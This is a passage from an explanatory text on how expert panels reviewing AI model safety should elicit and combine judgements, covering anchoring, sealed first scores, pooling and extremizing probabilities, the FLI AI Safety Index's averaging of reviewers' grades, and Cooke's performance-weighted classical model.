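People can also anchor on their own partial calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median estimate was 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median estimate was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but not nearly enough.

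Neither task is much like a safety review. In one, people had to start from the wheel's number, and in the other they had only five seconds to guess. An expert with two weeks and a long test report should be harder to sway with an arbitrary figure, but the figures in a safety report are not arbitrary, so they are harder to dismiss. Tversky and Kahneman warned that experienced researchers make the same kinds of error when they think intuitively, although their example was ignoring background frequencies, not anchoring.

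A small test in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* is closer to a panel setting. The researchers asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probability estimates, each with reasons, after falsifying three of the estimates and the reasons for them. He disputed all three. This is reassuring about whether reviewers catch glaring errors, but the test had only one reviewer and three false estimates. It also didn't measure how far the other nine estimates pulled his own views towards them. Measuring that would have required comparable experts to estimate the same twelve probabilities without seeing any figures.

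### When people see each other's answers

On a panel, the most likely anchor is another expert's score. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people see one another's estimates. They put 144 students at ETH Zurich into twelve groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders there were in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's individual estimates for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

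Seeing other answers made the students' estimates converge sharply but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. Even so, the students became more confident. The narrower range of answers would also have misled an outsider, because the truth tended to end up near the edge of that range or outside it.

The individual students did improve on average. With squared errors, the error of the combined estimate always equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the estimates. If diversity falls and the combined error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen by as much as diversity did. Looking at other people's answers is therefore sensible for a student who wants to earn more money, but much less useful to somebody who plans to average the answers anyway, and who would lose the warning that a wide spread gives.

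This result has two limitations. First, a few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary average, so Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's accuracy with the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, but the students who were shown an average saw the ordinary one. For the murders, the ordinary average of the first estimates was 838 and the geometric mean was 174, against a true figure of 198. Most of these students had guessed too low, so the inflated average moved their estimates in the right direction, and the combined error fell slightly. Other questions could have produced the opposite effect. Second, the students exchanged numbers without reasons, so the experiment can't show what happens when Expert E tells the others what is in the logs.

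A later simulation study, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), goes further and calls the question of whether social influence helps or harms overall "ill-defined". In its model, simulated people influence one another's opinions, and the outcome depends on how accurate and diverse the group was at the start. That seems right, and it is a good argument for private first scores. A panel judging a new AI model can't know how accurate its first opinions are. Recording them separately lets the panel compare them with the revised scores, which it can't do if the opinions have already merged.

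### Sealed scores with written reasons

The facilitator sets a deadline, collects each expert's scores and reasons privately, and shows them to nobody until the last set has arrived. Without this step, the first person to speak might set the figure that everyone else adjusts from. By the time discussion starts, each expert has a score on record and would have to change it openly.

Established protocols differ less on the first round of judgements than on almost any other step. According to Hanea and colleagues, they all have experts make their first judgements privately and give reasons, partly to guard against groupthink and deference to dominant personalities. The protocols keep contact beforehand to a minimum and use it to clear up misunderstandings. If one expert asks what an item means, the facilitator should send the answer to the whole panel.

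Experts may score differently if they know others will see their scores. In the Zurich experiment, students' first estimates varied more when they would not be shown one another's answers. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people may feel uneasy about publishing an estimate far from everyone else's. The difference came mainly from the questions about crime, so it may have another explanation. Still, a facilitator loses little by promising to circulate scores without names. Soares and colleagues describe a study in which three melanoma experts each gave probabilities privately, saw the others' judgements and reasons without names, and then revised their own probabilities.

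Sealing the first scores has a drawback, because an expert's own first score becomes an anchor. Hanea and colleagues report that data from several IDEA exercises suggest experts hold strongly to their initial judgements and move only when they hear good reasons. Some of this resistance is useful because it keeps experts from drifting towards the majority for no reason. But an expert who misread an item may keep defending a score based on that misreading. The facilitator can read the reasons as they come in and ask such an expert to score the item again before anyone sees the results.

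### Anchors in the evidence itself

Scoring alone doesn't stop experts from anchoring on a number they have all read in the same document. Warning them about anchoring would be easy, but whether such "de-biasing" works is an open research question, according to Hanea and colleagues. A panel can instead change what experts see and when, which doesn't require them to resist an influence they may not notice.

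#### The developer's conclusion

If a report begins by calling the risk very low, an expert may adjust from that rating and stop too soon, as the students did with the wheel's number. The organisers can prevent this by giving out the material in two stages. The experts first get the test methods, results and logs, and score the items about that evidence. Then they get the developer's argument, score the items about its reasoning, and can revise their earlier scores.

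The case for showing experts the raw evidence before the conclusion rests on general experiments about anchoring. A direct test would show half the experts the conclusion first and half the raw evidence first, then compare their scores. Showing the evidence first also has a drawback, because test results can be hard to interpret without knowing why the developer ran the test or which threat it was meant to represent. The organisers can explain this in neutral words and withhold only the conclusion. Even then, the developer has chosen which tests to run, and changing the reading order can't make up for missing ones.

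#### Baselines and earlier grades

A baseline is harder to handle because it is both an anchor and evidence. Someone estimating how many ransomware attacks would succeed with a model's help needs to know roughly how many succeed now. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment that shows why simply hiding such a figure would be a mistake. Participants read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each person described was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that 70 per cent of the group were engineers, and others were told 30 per cent. Both sets of participants gave essentially the same probabilities, even for a sketch written to contain no relevant information. When they had no sketch, they used the percentages correctly.

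People can therefore neglect a useful baseline as well as rely too heavily on a useless number. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) suspect that one expert neglected the baseline they had supplied. The expert's estimate was three times lower than that baseline.

For a few important items, the organisers can ask experts for an estimate, then give them the baseline and ask again. Recording both answers shows how much the baseline moved each expert. If all the estimates move to just above the baseline, the report should say that the result depends heavily on that figure. Asking twice doubles the work, so for other items the organisers may have to give the baseline at the start, with its source and the number of cases behind it to help experts judge how much weight it deserves.

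The previous model's grade raises a similar problem that is easier to solve. The panel should have the earlier test results from the beginning because they are useful, especially if the new model was given the same tests. The grade is an opinion of those results, so it can wait until the experts have given their first scores.

#### The order of the items

The blackboard experiment shows that people can give different answers to the same material when its order changes. Similarly, an expert who starts with the strongest evidence may score later rubric items generously. If all the experts use the same order, they share that error. Giving each expert a different random order lowers *c* in the formula, because it turns much of the shared error into individual error, which averaging can reduce.

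Some items need to stay together, because an expert has to know what a test covered before judging what its result means. The facilitator can shuffle groups of related items but keep the order within each group. Showing related questions side by side can also influence experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues suspect that seeing all the test tasks at once led their experts to raise their estimates as the tasks got harder.

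#### Names

An expert may score a company with a good reputation more leniently, or a competitor more harshly. Soares and colleagues treat this as motivational bias, which they distinguish from anchoring. In motivational bias, the expert's stake in the outcome or preference about it can distort judgement, even without a formal conflict of interest. Removing the developer's name gives that preference less chance to affect the score.

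Hiding names is easy for small pieces of evidence, such as the AI answers that the three psychiatrists rated. It is much harder for the full evidence on a leading model, because specialists could probably identify the model from the dates, tools and test names. Experts also need the name to score some items, such as whether the developer kept its earlier safety promises. A practical compromise is to hide names in transcripts and individual test reports, then reveal them when the experts reach the items that depend on them.

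#### The overall verdict

An expert who has already decided that a model is safe may interpret every item to fit that verdict. The mediating assessments protocol of Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony is meant to prevent this by having people assess the separate items before forming an overall verdict. The psychiatrists' closely matched scores for the severity and likelihood of harm give some indirect support for this concern.

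However, scoring the items first creates an anchor for the verdict. Tversky and Kahneman report that people offered a choice of bets preferred drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, putting each marble back before the next draw, to drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The chance of drawing seven in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, compared with 0.5 for the single draw. They think that people start from the 90 per cent and adjust too little, and they warn that the same habit makes people underestimate the chance of failure in complex systems.

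A safety case can have the same structure. If it depends on seven independent claims, each with a 0.9 probability of being true, the probability that all seven are true is also 0.48. An expert who has just written 0.9 seven times could easily give the whole case 0.8. Before asking for an overall probability, the facilitator should show the experts this calculation and explain that real claims are seldom fully independent.

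### Why the range comes before the best guess

When a panel estimates a quantity, the expert's own best guess can be an anchor. The IDEA protocol uses a four-part question to reduce its pull. Suppose the panel wants to know how many novices out of 100 would complete a certain laboratory procedure with the model's help. One expert might answer like this:

| Question, in order | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the lowest plausible number? | 5 |
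| What is the highest plausible number? | 40 |
| What is your best guess? | 15 |
| How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest? | 80% |

Experts give the low and high ends of their range before their best guess, so that they first think about what could make the number very low or very high. If the best guess came first, they would probably build the range around it and make the range too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman cite studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the truth 98 per cent of the time, but the truth fell outside for about 30 per cent of the questions. People with sophisticated knowledge also tended to give ranges that were too narrow. Experts choose their own level of confidence, so they do not have to widen a range to match a percentage that somebody else has set.

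Tversky and Kahneman showed that the form of a question can change how well people judge their own uncertainty. For 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group gave values that they thought the true figure had a 10 per cent chance of falling beyond. The true figure fell beyond them 24 per cent of the time, so the group was overconfident. A second group saw the first group's median answers and estimated the chance that the true figure fell beyond them. Their estimates averaged 34 per cent and the actual rate was 26 per cent, so they were slightly underconfident. This makes the reasoning behind the four-part question plausible, but the study did not test that question.

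There is less evidence for the question than its popularity suggests. Murray and colleagues used it because the IDEA guidance credits it with reducing systematic errors in experts' confidence. Hanea and colleagues recommend always asking for a lowest and highest value, but they call the belief that this improves the best guess for a one-off event "a sensible but insufficiently tested intuition". They also see a difficulty with such events, because nobody could ever check whether, for example, the probability that a particular model causes a disaster really lay between 0.01 and 0.05. For these cases, they suggest asking for the range to prompt thought and using only the best guess in later calculations. Where possible, they prefer to ask about a frequency, as in the example of the 100 novices.

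Murray and colleagues also examined the ranges their nine cybersecurity experts gave. They reasoned that an expert whose best guess was far from the group's average should be less certain and give a wider range. The correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts therefore seem to have paid little attention to how unusual their estimates were, or to have had grounds for confidence that the others lacked. Expert E, the only one to mention the logs, would have been right to give a narrow range far from everyone else's. Only questions with known answers could distinguish the overconfident experts from the well-informed ones.

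The four-part question also takes time. A model of ransomware attacks on small companies could require 50 estimates from each expert, which means 200 numbers and 50 written reasons in each round. Hanea and colleagues pass on advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable. A safety panel could use the full question only for the few quantities that matter most to its verdict. For an ordinary item scored from 0 to 4, it could ask for the lowest and highest scores the expert would defend, and then for the score itself.

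## How should the panel's scores be averaged?

The invented panel scored one item 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0. The mean is 2.4, the trimmed mean is 2.67 and the median is 3. If the pass mark is 3, the item passes on the median and fails on the other two. Whoever commissioned the panel should therefore choose which average to use before seeing any scores, because afterwards they could easily pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

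### Which average suits the grades?

To get the mean, the facilitator adds the grades and divides by five. The median is the middle grade when all five are in order. To get the trimmed mean, the facilitator drops the highest and lowest grades, here A's 4 and E's 0, and averages the rest, which gives (3 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 2.67.

Most of the difference comes from Expert E, who gave a 0 because the testers had counted refusals as failures. The other four grades average 3, so E's 0 lowers the mean by 0.6. The median and the trimmed mean would not change if E had given a 2 instead, so neither reflects how serious E thought the fault was. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether E is right about the fault.

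| Average | Result | Error if E is right and the item deserves a 0 | Error if E misread the logs and it deserves a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 0 |

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about probabilities. The median's resistance to outliers is an advantage unless the outliers lie in the direction of the truth, when the mean does better. Here the mean does only slightly better, because 2.4 is still an inaccurate score for worthless tests.

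An outlying grade may come from a careless expert or from the only one who read the logs, and no formula can distinguish the two. If the averages differ by half a grade or more, the facilitator should therefore check the outlier's reasons before calculating a final result. Trimming extreme grades makes more sense for a large panel, where nobody has time to follow up every odd grade and some will come from people who read the scale backwards.

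The mean also assumes that every step on the scale is worth the same. In the fuller rubric for this item, the step from 0 to 1 separates useless results from results of some use, while the step from 3 to 4 separates thorough testing from exhaustive testing. Suppose the panel grades a second test report 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Its mean is 2.2, below the first report's 2.4. If the step from 0 to 1 counts as three ordinary steps, the grades 0 to 4 are worth 0, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points. The second report then ranks higher, with a mean of 4.2 against 4.0, although the experts' grades are the same.

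The trimmed mean has the same weakness. The median does not, because the first report's middle grade is higher than the second's however much each step is worth. With an even number of experts, though, there are two middle grades, and averaging them again requires assuming what the steps are worth. A report can also simply list the grades, which takes one line for a panel of five.

### Two ways to pool probabilities

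Each expert also gave a probability that the model cannot seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. *Linear pooling* takes the arithmetic mean of the *n* probabilities:

*p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

For the invented panel, this is (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.40) / 5, or 0.81.

*Logarithmic pooling* works with odds. The odds of a claim are *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. The facilitator takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds, by multiplying them and taking the *n*th root, and then converts the result back to a probability:

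*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and *p* = *O* / (1 + *O*)

The panel's odds are 99, 19, 9, 4 and 0.667. Their product is about 45,144 and its fifth root is 8.53, which gives a probability of 8.53 / 9.53, or 0.895. The median probability is 0.90. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that logarithmic pooling takes the ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is about as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.91.

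The choice between the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds matters little in the middle of the range. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), which calls these by far the two most studied methods, gives the example of three weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10, 25 and 70 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 35 per cent and the geometric mean of the odds gives 31 per cent. Near 0 or 1, the two methods can give very different results. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 20 and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 in 96.

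The geometric mean is also sensitive to near-certain answers. If Expert A had said 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the arithmetic mean would have risen by only 0.002, but the geometric result would have risen from 0.895 to 0.955. An answer of exactly 1 has infinite odds, so analysts replace it with something slightly lower, and their choice of replacement can have a large effect. If A had said 1, the panel's doubt would be 6.9 per cent with a replacement of 0.999, but 1.8 per cent with 0.999999.

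### When is each rule correct?

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right rule depends on how the experts' evidence is related. They derive the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability, mainly for two reports about one yes-or-no question.

Averaging is correct when the reports describe alternative situations and only one of them is real. The invented panel partly fits this description, since either the refusals spoiled the tests or they didn't. Experts A to D average 0.91 and E gives 0.40. If *w* is the probability that E is right about the logs, a sensible combined figure is 0.40*w* + 0.91(1 − *w*). Taking the plain mean of the five scores is equivalent to setting *w* to 0.2 because E is one of five people, which has nothing to do with the logs. If somebody checks the logs and confirms the fault, *w* is close to 1 and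 the combined figure is close to 0.40.

If the experts have independent evidence and began with the same opinion, multiplying their odds is correct. Suppose two experts both start at even odds, see different evidence, and each arrive at 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. Their combined evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Averaging would leave it at 0.80 and waste half the evidence. But multiplying the invented panel's odds would give about 45,000 to 1 in favour of the claim, which overstates the evidence because the five experts mostly read the same test report and the calculation would count it five times.

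The geometric mean of the odds is correct for two experts who merely repeat the same evidence. It is also correct if both are overconfident and give log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies.

Tammet and colleagues then simulated gamblers who bet according to each rule, and measured how much more slowly each gambler's money grew than that of someone who knew the true probabilities. The losses below are in bits per round, and a loss of one bit halves the gambler's money relative to that person's.

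| How the two reports arise | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative situations | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Overconfident experts with independent evidence | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

A gambler who loses 0.089 bits a round relative to the ideal gambler has about 54 per cent of the ideal gambler's money after ten rounds. In these simulations, which have only two sources, the geometric mean looks like a safe compromise because it is best or nearly best in two of the three cases. The losses are averages over many different probabilities, so they don't show how the rules perform when a panel is nearly certain.

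### Extremizing

To extremize a pooled probability is to push it further from one half, towards whichever end it is already nearer. One way is to raise the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

*p* = *O*ᵃ / (1 + *O*ᵃ)

With *a* = 1.5, the invented panel's pooled odds of 8.53 become 24.9, and the probability rises from 0.895 to 0.96.

There is a good argument for extremizing the average, which means pushing it further towards the extreme, although this can look like exaggeration. An expert who has seen only part of the evidence should be cautious, and the average of several cautious answers is still cautious, even if the experts have seen all the evidence between them. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that a weighted average needs extremizing because it doesn't fully combine the forecasters' information. *Combining Probability Forecasts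 and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for a pooling rule very similar to the average of log-odds, that a small push towards the extreme is more likely to improve the result than to harm it on any non-trivial problem, although it isn't guaranteed to help.

The argument for extremizing is weaker when all the members of a safety panel have read the same documents, because their agreement adds little evidence. Extremizing is especially unsuitable for the invented panel because it moves the result further from the answer of E, the expert with extra information.

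### What forecasting records show

The arithmetic mean has a long record of beating individual forecasters. However, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues note that it tends towards one half and is sensitive to outliers. They add that averaging log-odds has done better than other standard methods in earlier work on experts' probabilities. Extremizing improved scores in the forecasting tournaments that Tammet and colleagues cite.

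Hanea and colleagues compared the mean, the median, the average of log-odds and an extremized mean, along with many weighted averages, on three sets of judgements with known outcomes. Two sets came from a US intelligence tournament about political, economic and military events. In the third, people at a two-day workshop judged whether 25 findings from social and behavioural science would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Most of the methods performed very similarly, although the majority beat the plain mean and the median. (Some of the weighted averages gave more influence to people who seemed likely to be accurate, which raises questions of its own.)

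Health economists have mostly used the simplest method, linear pooling. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* found 14 studies that combined experts' answers mathematically, and nine of them used linear pooling. The researchers who chose it justified this by the lack of published evidence that more complex methods work better.

The replication workshop is the closest of these to a safety panel, since its members read a study and judged how far to believe its claim. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that structured groups were right on 21 of 25 research claims, an accuracy of 84 per cent. This is encouraging for structured groups but is little help in choosing a pooling rule. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two reports, the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds and multiplied odds fall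 on the same side of one half, so counting right and wrong answers can't show which rule is better.

### Why small doubts change the comparison

A decision about a dangerous model will usually depend on how much doubt remains about a safety claim, rather than on whether the claim is more likely true than false. That remaining doubt differs by a factor of five between the averaging rules.

| Rule | Pooled probability | Remaining doubt |
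|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.81 | 19 per cent |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.895 | 10.5 per cent |
| Median | 0.90 | 10 per cent |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with *a* = 1.5 | 0.96 | 3.9 per cent |

Tammet and colleagues send an AI system's answer for human review if the chance of a fault is greater than the cost of the review divided by the loss from releasing a faulty answer. The same reasoning applies to a whole model. If the loss from a harmful release would be 20 times the loss from a delay, and the delay would prevent the harm, the developer should delay whenever the doubt exceeds 5 per cent. The developer should therefore delay under the first three rules in the table and release under the extremized one. If the loss from a harmful release would be only seven times the loss from a delay, the threshold is about 14 per cent, and the developer should delay only under the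 arithmetic mean.

Forecasting tournaments provide little help with doubts of this size, because an averaging rule could win a tournament and still be badly wrong about rare disasters. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. If an event has a 1 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 1 per cent will have an average squared error of 0.0099, and one who says 0.1 per cent will have 0.00998. The second forecaster has understated the risk tenfold but scores less than 1 per cent worse.

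It is also hard to decide how much to extremize, because analysts usually choose the amount that would have worked best on questions with known answers. Hanea and colleagues did this for their extremized mean and acknowledge that it's impossible without known outcomes. They reused the setting from the 25 research findings on later claims of the same kind, which is reasonable if the claims and the groups are alike. Applied to the invented panel, that setting would raise the mean from 0.81 to 0.994. No comparable set of settled safety claims exists to show whether such a correction is justified. If a developer withholds a model because the panel was worried, nobody may learn whether the worry was right.

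For a safety claim that most of the panel believes, the arithmetic mean seems the better headline figure, reported alongside the geometric result and the individual answers. It keeps a dissenter's doubt visible. Its known fault is that it pulls the result towards one half, but for such a claim this means too little confidence, which is usually the less harmful mistake. If most experts thought the claim was false, the same pull would make the model look safer than they believed. Extremizing should wait until safety panels have a track record of their own.

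### Seven reviewers and nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent example of averaging experts' grades, though it rates AI companies rather than the safety evidence for any one model. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In the first edition of the index (2024), seven reviewers graded six companies on 42 indicators.

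For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, such as whether a company runs human uplift trials and whether it has a published whistleblowing policy. The indicators belong to six domains:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Seven outside experts received the same grading sheets, and each gave every company one letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could give the most weight to uplift trials and another to outside testing. The institute then converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, took the plain average of the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domains. Individual grades are confidential.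 The report describes no round of discussion or revision, so reviewers had no set occasion to tell each other about something important they had noticed.

#### Why 2.66 is not 2.55

Anthropic came first with 2.66. Its published domain letters are C+, B−, B−, D+, B and B+, which are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. These average 2.55.

The gap is probably due to rounding. If the institute averages the exact domain scores but rounds each one down to a letter for publication, the average of the letters will be lower than the total. The overall grades fit this explanation, because a 2.66 is shown as a C+ even though it is very close to a B− (2.7). All nine companies' totals are also higher than the average of their letters. The same gap appears in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), where Anthropic scored 2.67 and its letters average 2.50.

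Rounding scores to letter grades can mislead readers who compare the letters. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, and its grade on the scorecard fell from C+ to C, with a downward arrow. The 2.28 is still listed as a C+ elsewhere in the July report. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added two indicators. Any of these changes could have moved the score by 0.03 even if OpenAI had done nothing differently.

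#### What one strict reviewer can do

Suppose three reviewers grade each domain, and all of them think a company deserves a B− (2.7) in every one. A stricter reviewer then replaces one of them, sees the same evidence and gives a C− (1.7). This table is invented, and its letter grades are rounded down.

| Where the strict reviewer grades | First domain | Each other domain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
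| Nowhere | 2.70 (B−) | 2.70 (B−) | 2.70 (B−) |
| First domain only | 2.37 (C+) | 2.70 (B−) | 2.64 (C+) |
| All six domains | 2.37 (C+) | 2.37 (C+) | 2.37 (C+) |

When the strict reviewer grades only the first domain, the company looks weaker there even though its conduct is equally good in every domain, and its overall grade drops a step. A strict reviewer who grades all six domains lowers the total much more but doesn't make any one domain look weaker than the others.

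Strict reviewers affect companies' grades more than their ranking, because reviewers grade every company in their domains and a strict one marks them all down. But a company that already has an F can't be marked lower, so strictness narrows the gap between the worst companies and those just above them.

Existential safety was the weakest domain in July 2026, and one severe reviewer probably doesn't fully explain this. Anthropic got a D+ there, a full point below its next-lowest grade. With three reviewers, one would have had to grade about three points below the other two to cause that gap alone. In the previous edition, which had a slightly different panel, no company got above a D in that domain.

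#### The institute's reasons, and what it could publish

The Future of Life Institute did not fix the weights, so that reviewers could emphasise what they considered most critical. It assigned domains by expertise because the index covers technical research, governance and policy. The grading sheets describe absolute standards rather than a ranking, to keep expectations consistent across companies. These reasons are sensible. For example, a specialist in whistleblowing law may have little to say about laboratory tests.

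The institute also acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting reviewers choose weights can make scoring less consistent between reviewers and domains. It relies mainly on public information, cannot verify companies' claims independently, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey.

Reviewers handled missing evidence differently. Some found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reported incidents. All three companies got an F for governance and accountability, and the grade doesn't show this difference between reviewers.

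The institute could show such disagreements without naming anyone by publishing the number of reviewers in each domain and their lowest and highest grades. A domain score of 2.0 could come from three Cs, which suggest a mediocre company, or from an A, a C and an F, which suggest a dispute that a reader could understand only with the reviewers' reasons. If only two or three people graded a domain, even the range might reveal who gave which grade, so the institute might have to combine domains before publishing the range.

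The spread would also help readers judge small gaps. Z.ai is fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud is sixth with 0.87, but the average of the published letters puts Alibaba Cloud ahead, at 0.68 to 0.57. Suppose three reviewers' grades in a domain typically scatter by 0.7 of a point and the errors are independent. The standard error is then 0.7/√3, or 0.40, for a domain score and 0.40/√6, or about 0.16, for the overall score. A gap of 0.01 would be meaningless by that standard. The standard is a little too strict, because a reviewer who grades both companies harshly doesn't affect the gap between them. The institute has the individual grades, so it could calculate the gap for each reviewer and report how many put Z.ai ahead.

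## Should experts with a better record count for more?

A plain average gives reliable and unreliable experts the same influence. If the organisers can tell them apart, they could give the reliable ones more influence. The best-known way to do this is Roger Cooke's method, usually called the classical model, which weights experts by their results on test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

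### How the classical model works

The experts answer both the test questions and the real questions by giving a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each quantity. They are claiming a 5 per cent chance that the truth lies below the first figure, an even chance that it lies below the second, and a 5 per cent chance that it lies above the third. The three figures divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's claims are right, the truth should fall into these intervals 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

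Suppose two invented experts, L and M, answer ten test questions about AI evaluations whose results are still unpublished. One question asks what percentage of a set of hacking tasks a model completed. L answers 10, 25 and 40, and M answers 50, 55 and 60. The true figure is 30, which is inside L's range and below all of M's. Over the ten questions, the true answers fall like this:

| | Below the 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th |
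|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert L | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Expert M | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The calibration score measures how well an expert's row fits the expected one. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula. With *N* questions, let *s*ᵢ be the share of true answers in interval *i* and *p*ᵢ the expected share. The analyst calculates

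2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

and looks up the chance of a value at least that large in the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The formula gives 1.50 for L and 10.62 for M, so their calibration scores are 0.68 and 0.014. In other words, an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would still do as badly as L 68 per cent of the time, through luck, but as badly as M only 1.4 per cent of the time. An expert whose range caught the truth every time, with five answers on each side of the median, would score 0.55. That is lower than L's score, because a 90 per cent range ought to miss about once in ten questions.

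Any expert can include the truth by giving a wide enough range, so the information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the truth, here 10 to 60, and might extend it by a tenth of its length at each end, giving 5 to 65. If *r*ᵢ is the share of that span covered by the expert's interval *i*, the score is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ). L's four intervals cover 5, 15, 15 and 25 of the 60 points, which gives a score of 0.40. M's cover 45, 5, 5 and 5, which gives 1.36. For simplicity, suppose these are also their average scores over all ten questions.

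An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

| | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert L | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 93% |
| Expert M | 0.014 | 1.36 | 0.019 | 7% |

M has more than three times L's information score but only about a fiftieth of L's calibration score. Differences in calibration usually outweigh differences in information, because calibration scores can differ between experts by factors of thousands, while information scores vary much less.

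The last step is to apply a cut-off, giving no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below it. The cut-off is meant to encourage honesty, because with it experts can maximise their long-run expected score only by giving the percentiles they really believe. The theory doesn't determine where to put it, so the analyst tries different levels, scores each resulting combination on the test questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the best. With L and M, the only options are to use L alone or to combine the two. L alone scores 0.27, so M keeps the 7 per cent weight only if the combined distribution scores higher.

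### How large is the gain?

*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the classical model were well calibrated.

The main comparison with equal weights is *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), which uses the same applications, carried out between 2006 and March 2015. Their subjects ranged from volcanoes to child health insurance, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. On the questions used to set the weights, the weighted combination did better than the equal one in 32 of the 33 studies, and its combined score (calibration times information) was typically 3.36 times as high. This comparison favours weighting because the weights were fitted to the same answers. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights with 80 per cent of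 the questions, scored the result on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted combination then did better in 26 studies, and its score was typically 1.44 times as high.

The remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equal ones but less well calibrated. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) found the same pattern in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, which extended the collection to 49 studies. Weighting did better in 42 of them, with an average calibration score of 0.43 on new questions, against 0.54 for equal weights. They consider this loss of calibration modest, and a perfectly calibrated expert would average only 0.5. But a safety panel may prefer the wider range, because the outcome it most needs to know about could lie near the end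 of that range.

Performance weighting also improved single best guesses. Cooke and colleagues used the plain average of the experts' medians as their benchmark. Taking the median of an equally weighted combination of the experts' full distributions instead cut the typical error by about 32 per cent, and adding performance weights brought the cut to about 39 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions, which a panel can do without test questions.

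### Clemen's objections and Cooke's replies

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the method's weights still help on questions that were not used to set them, and whether the method encourages experts to report honestly on each question.

To test the first point, he left out one test question at a time, set the weights using the others, and predicted the missing answer. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which luck could easily explain. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) objected that leaving out one question shifts weight towards whoever did badly on it.

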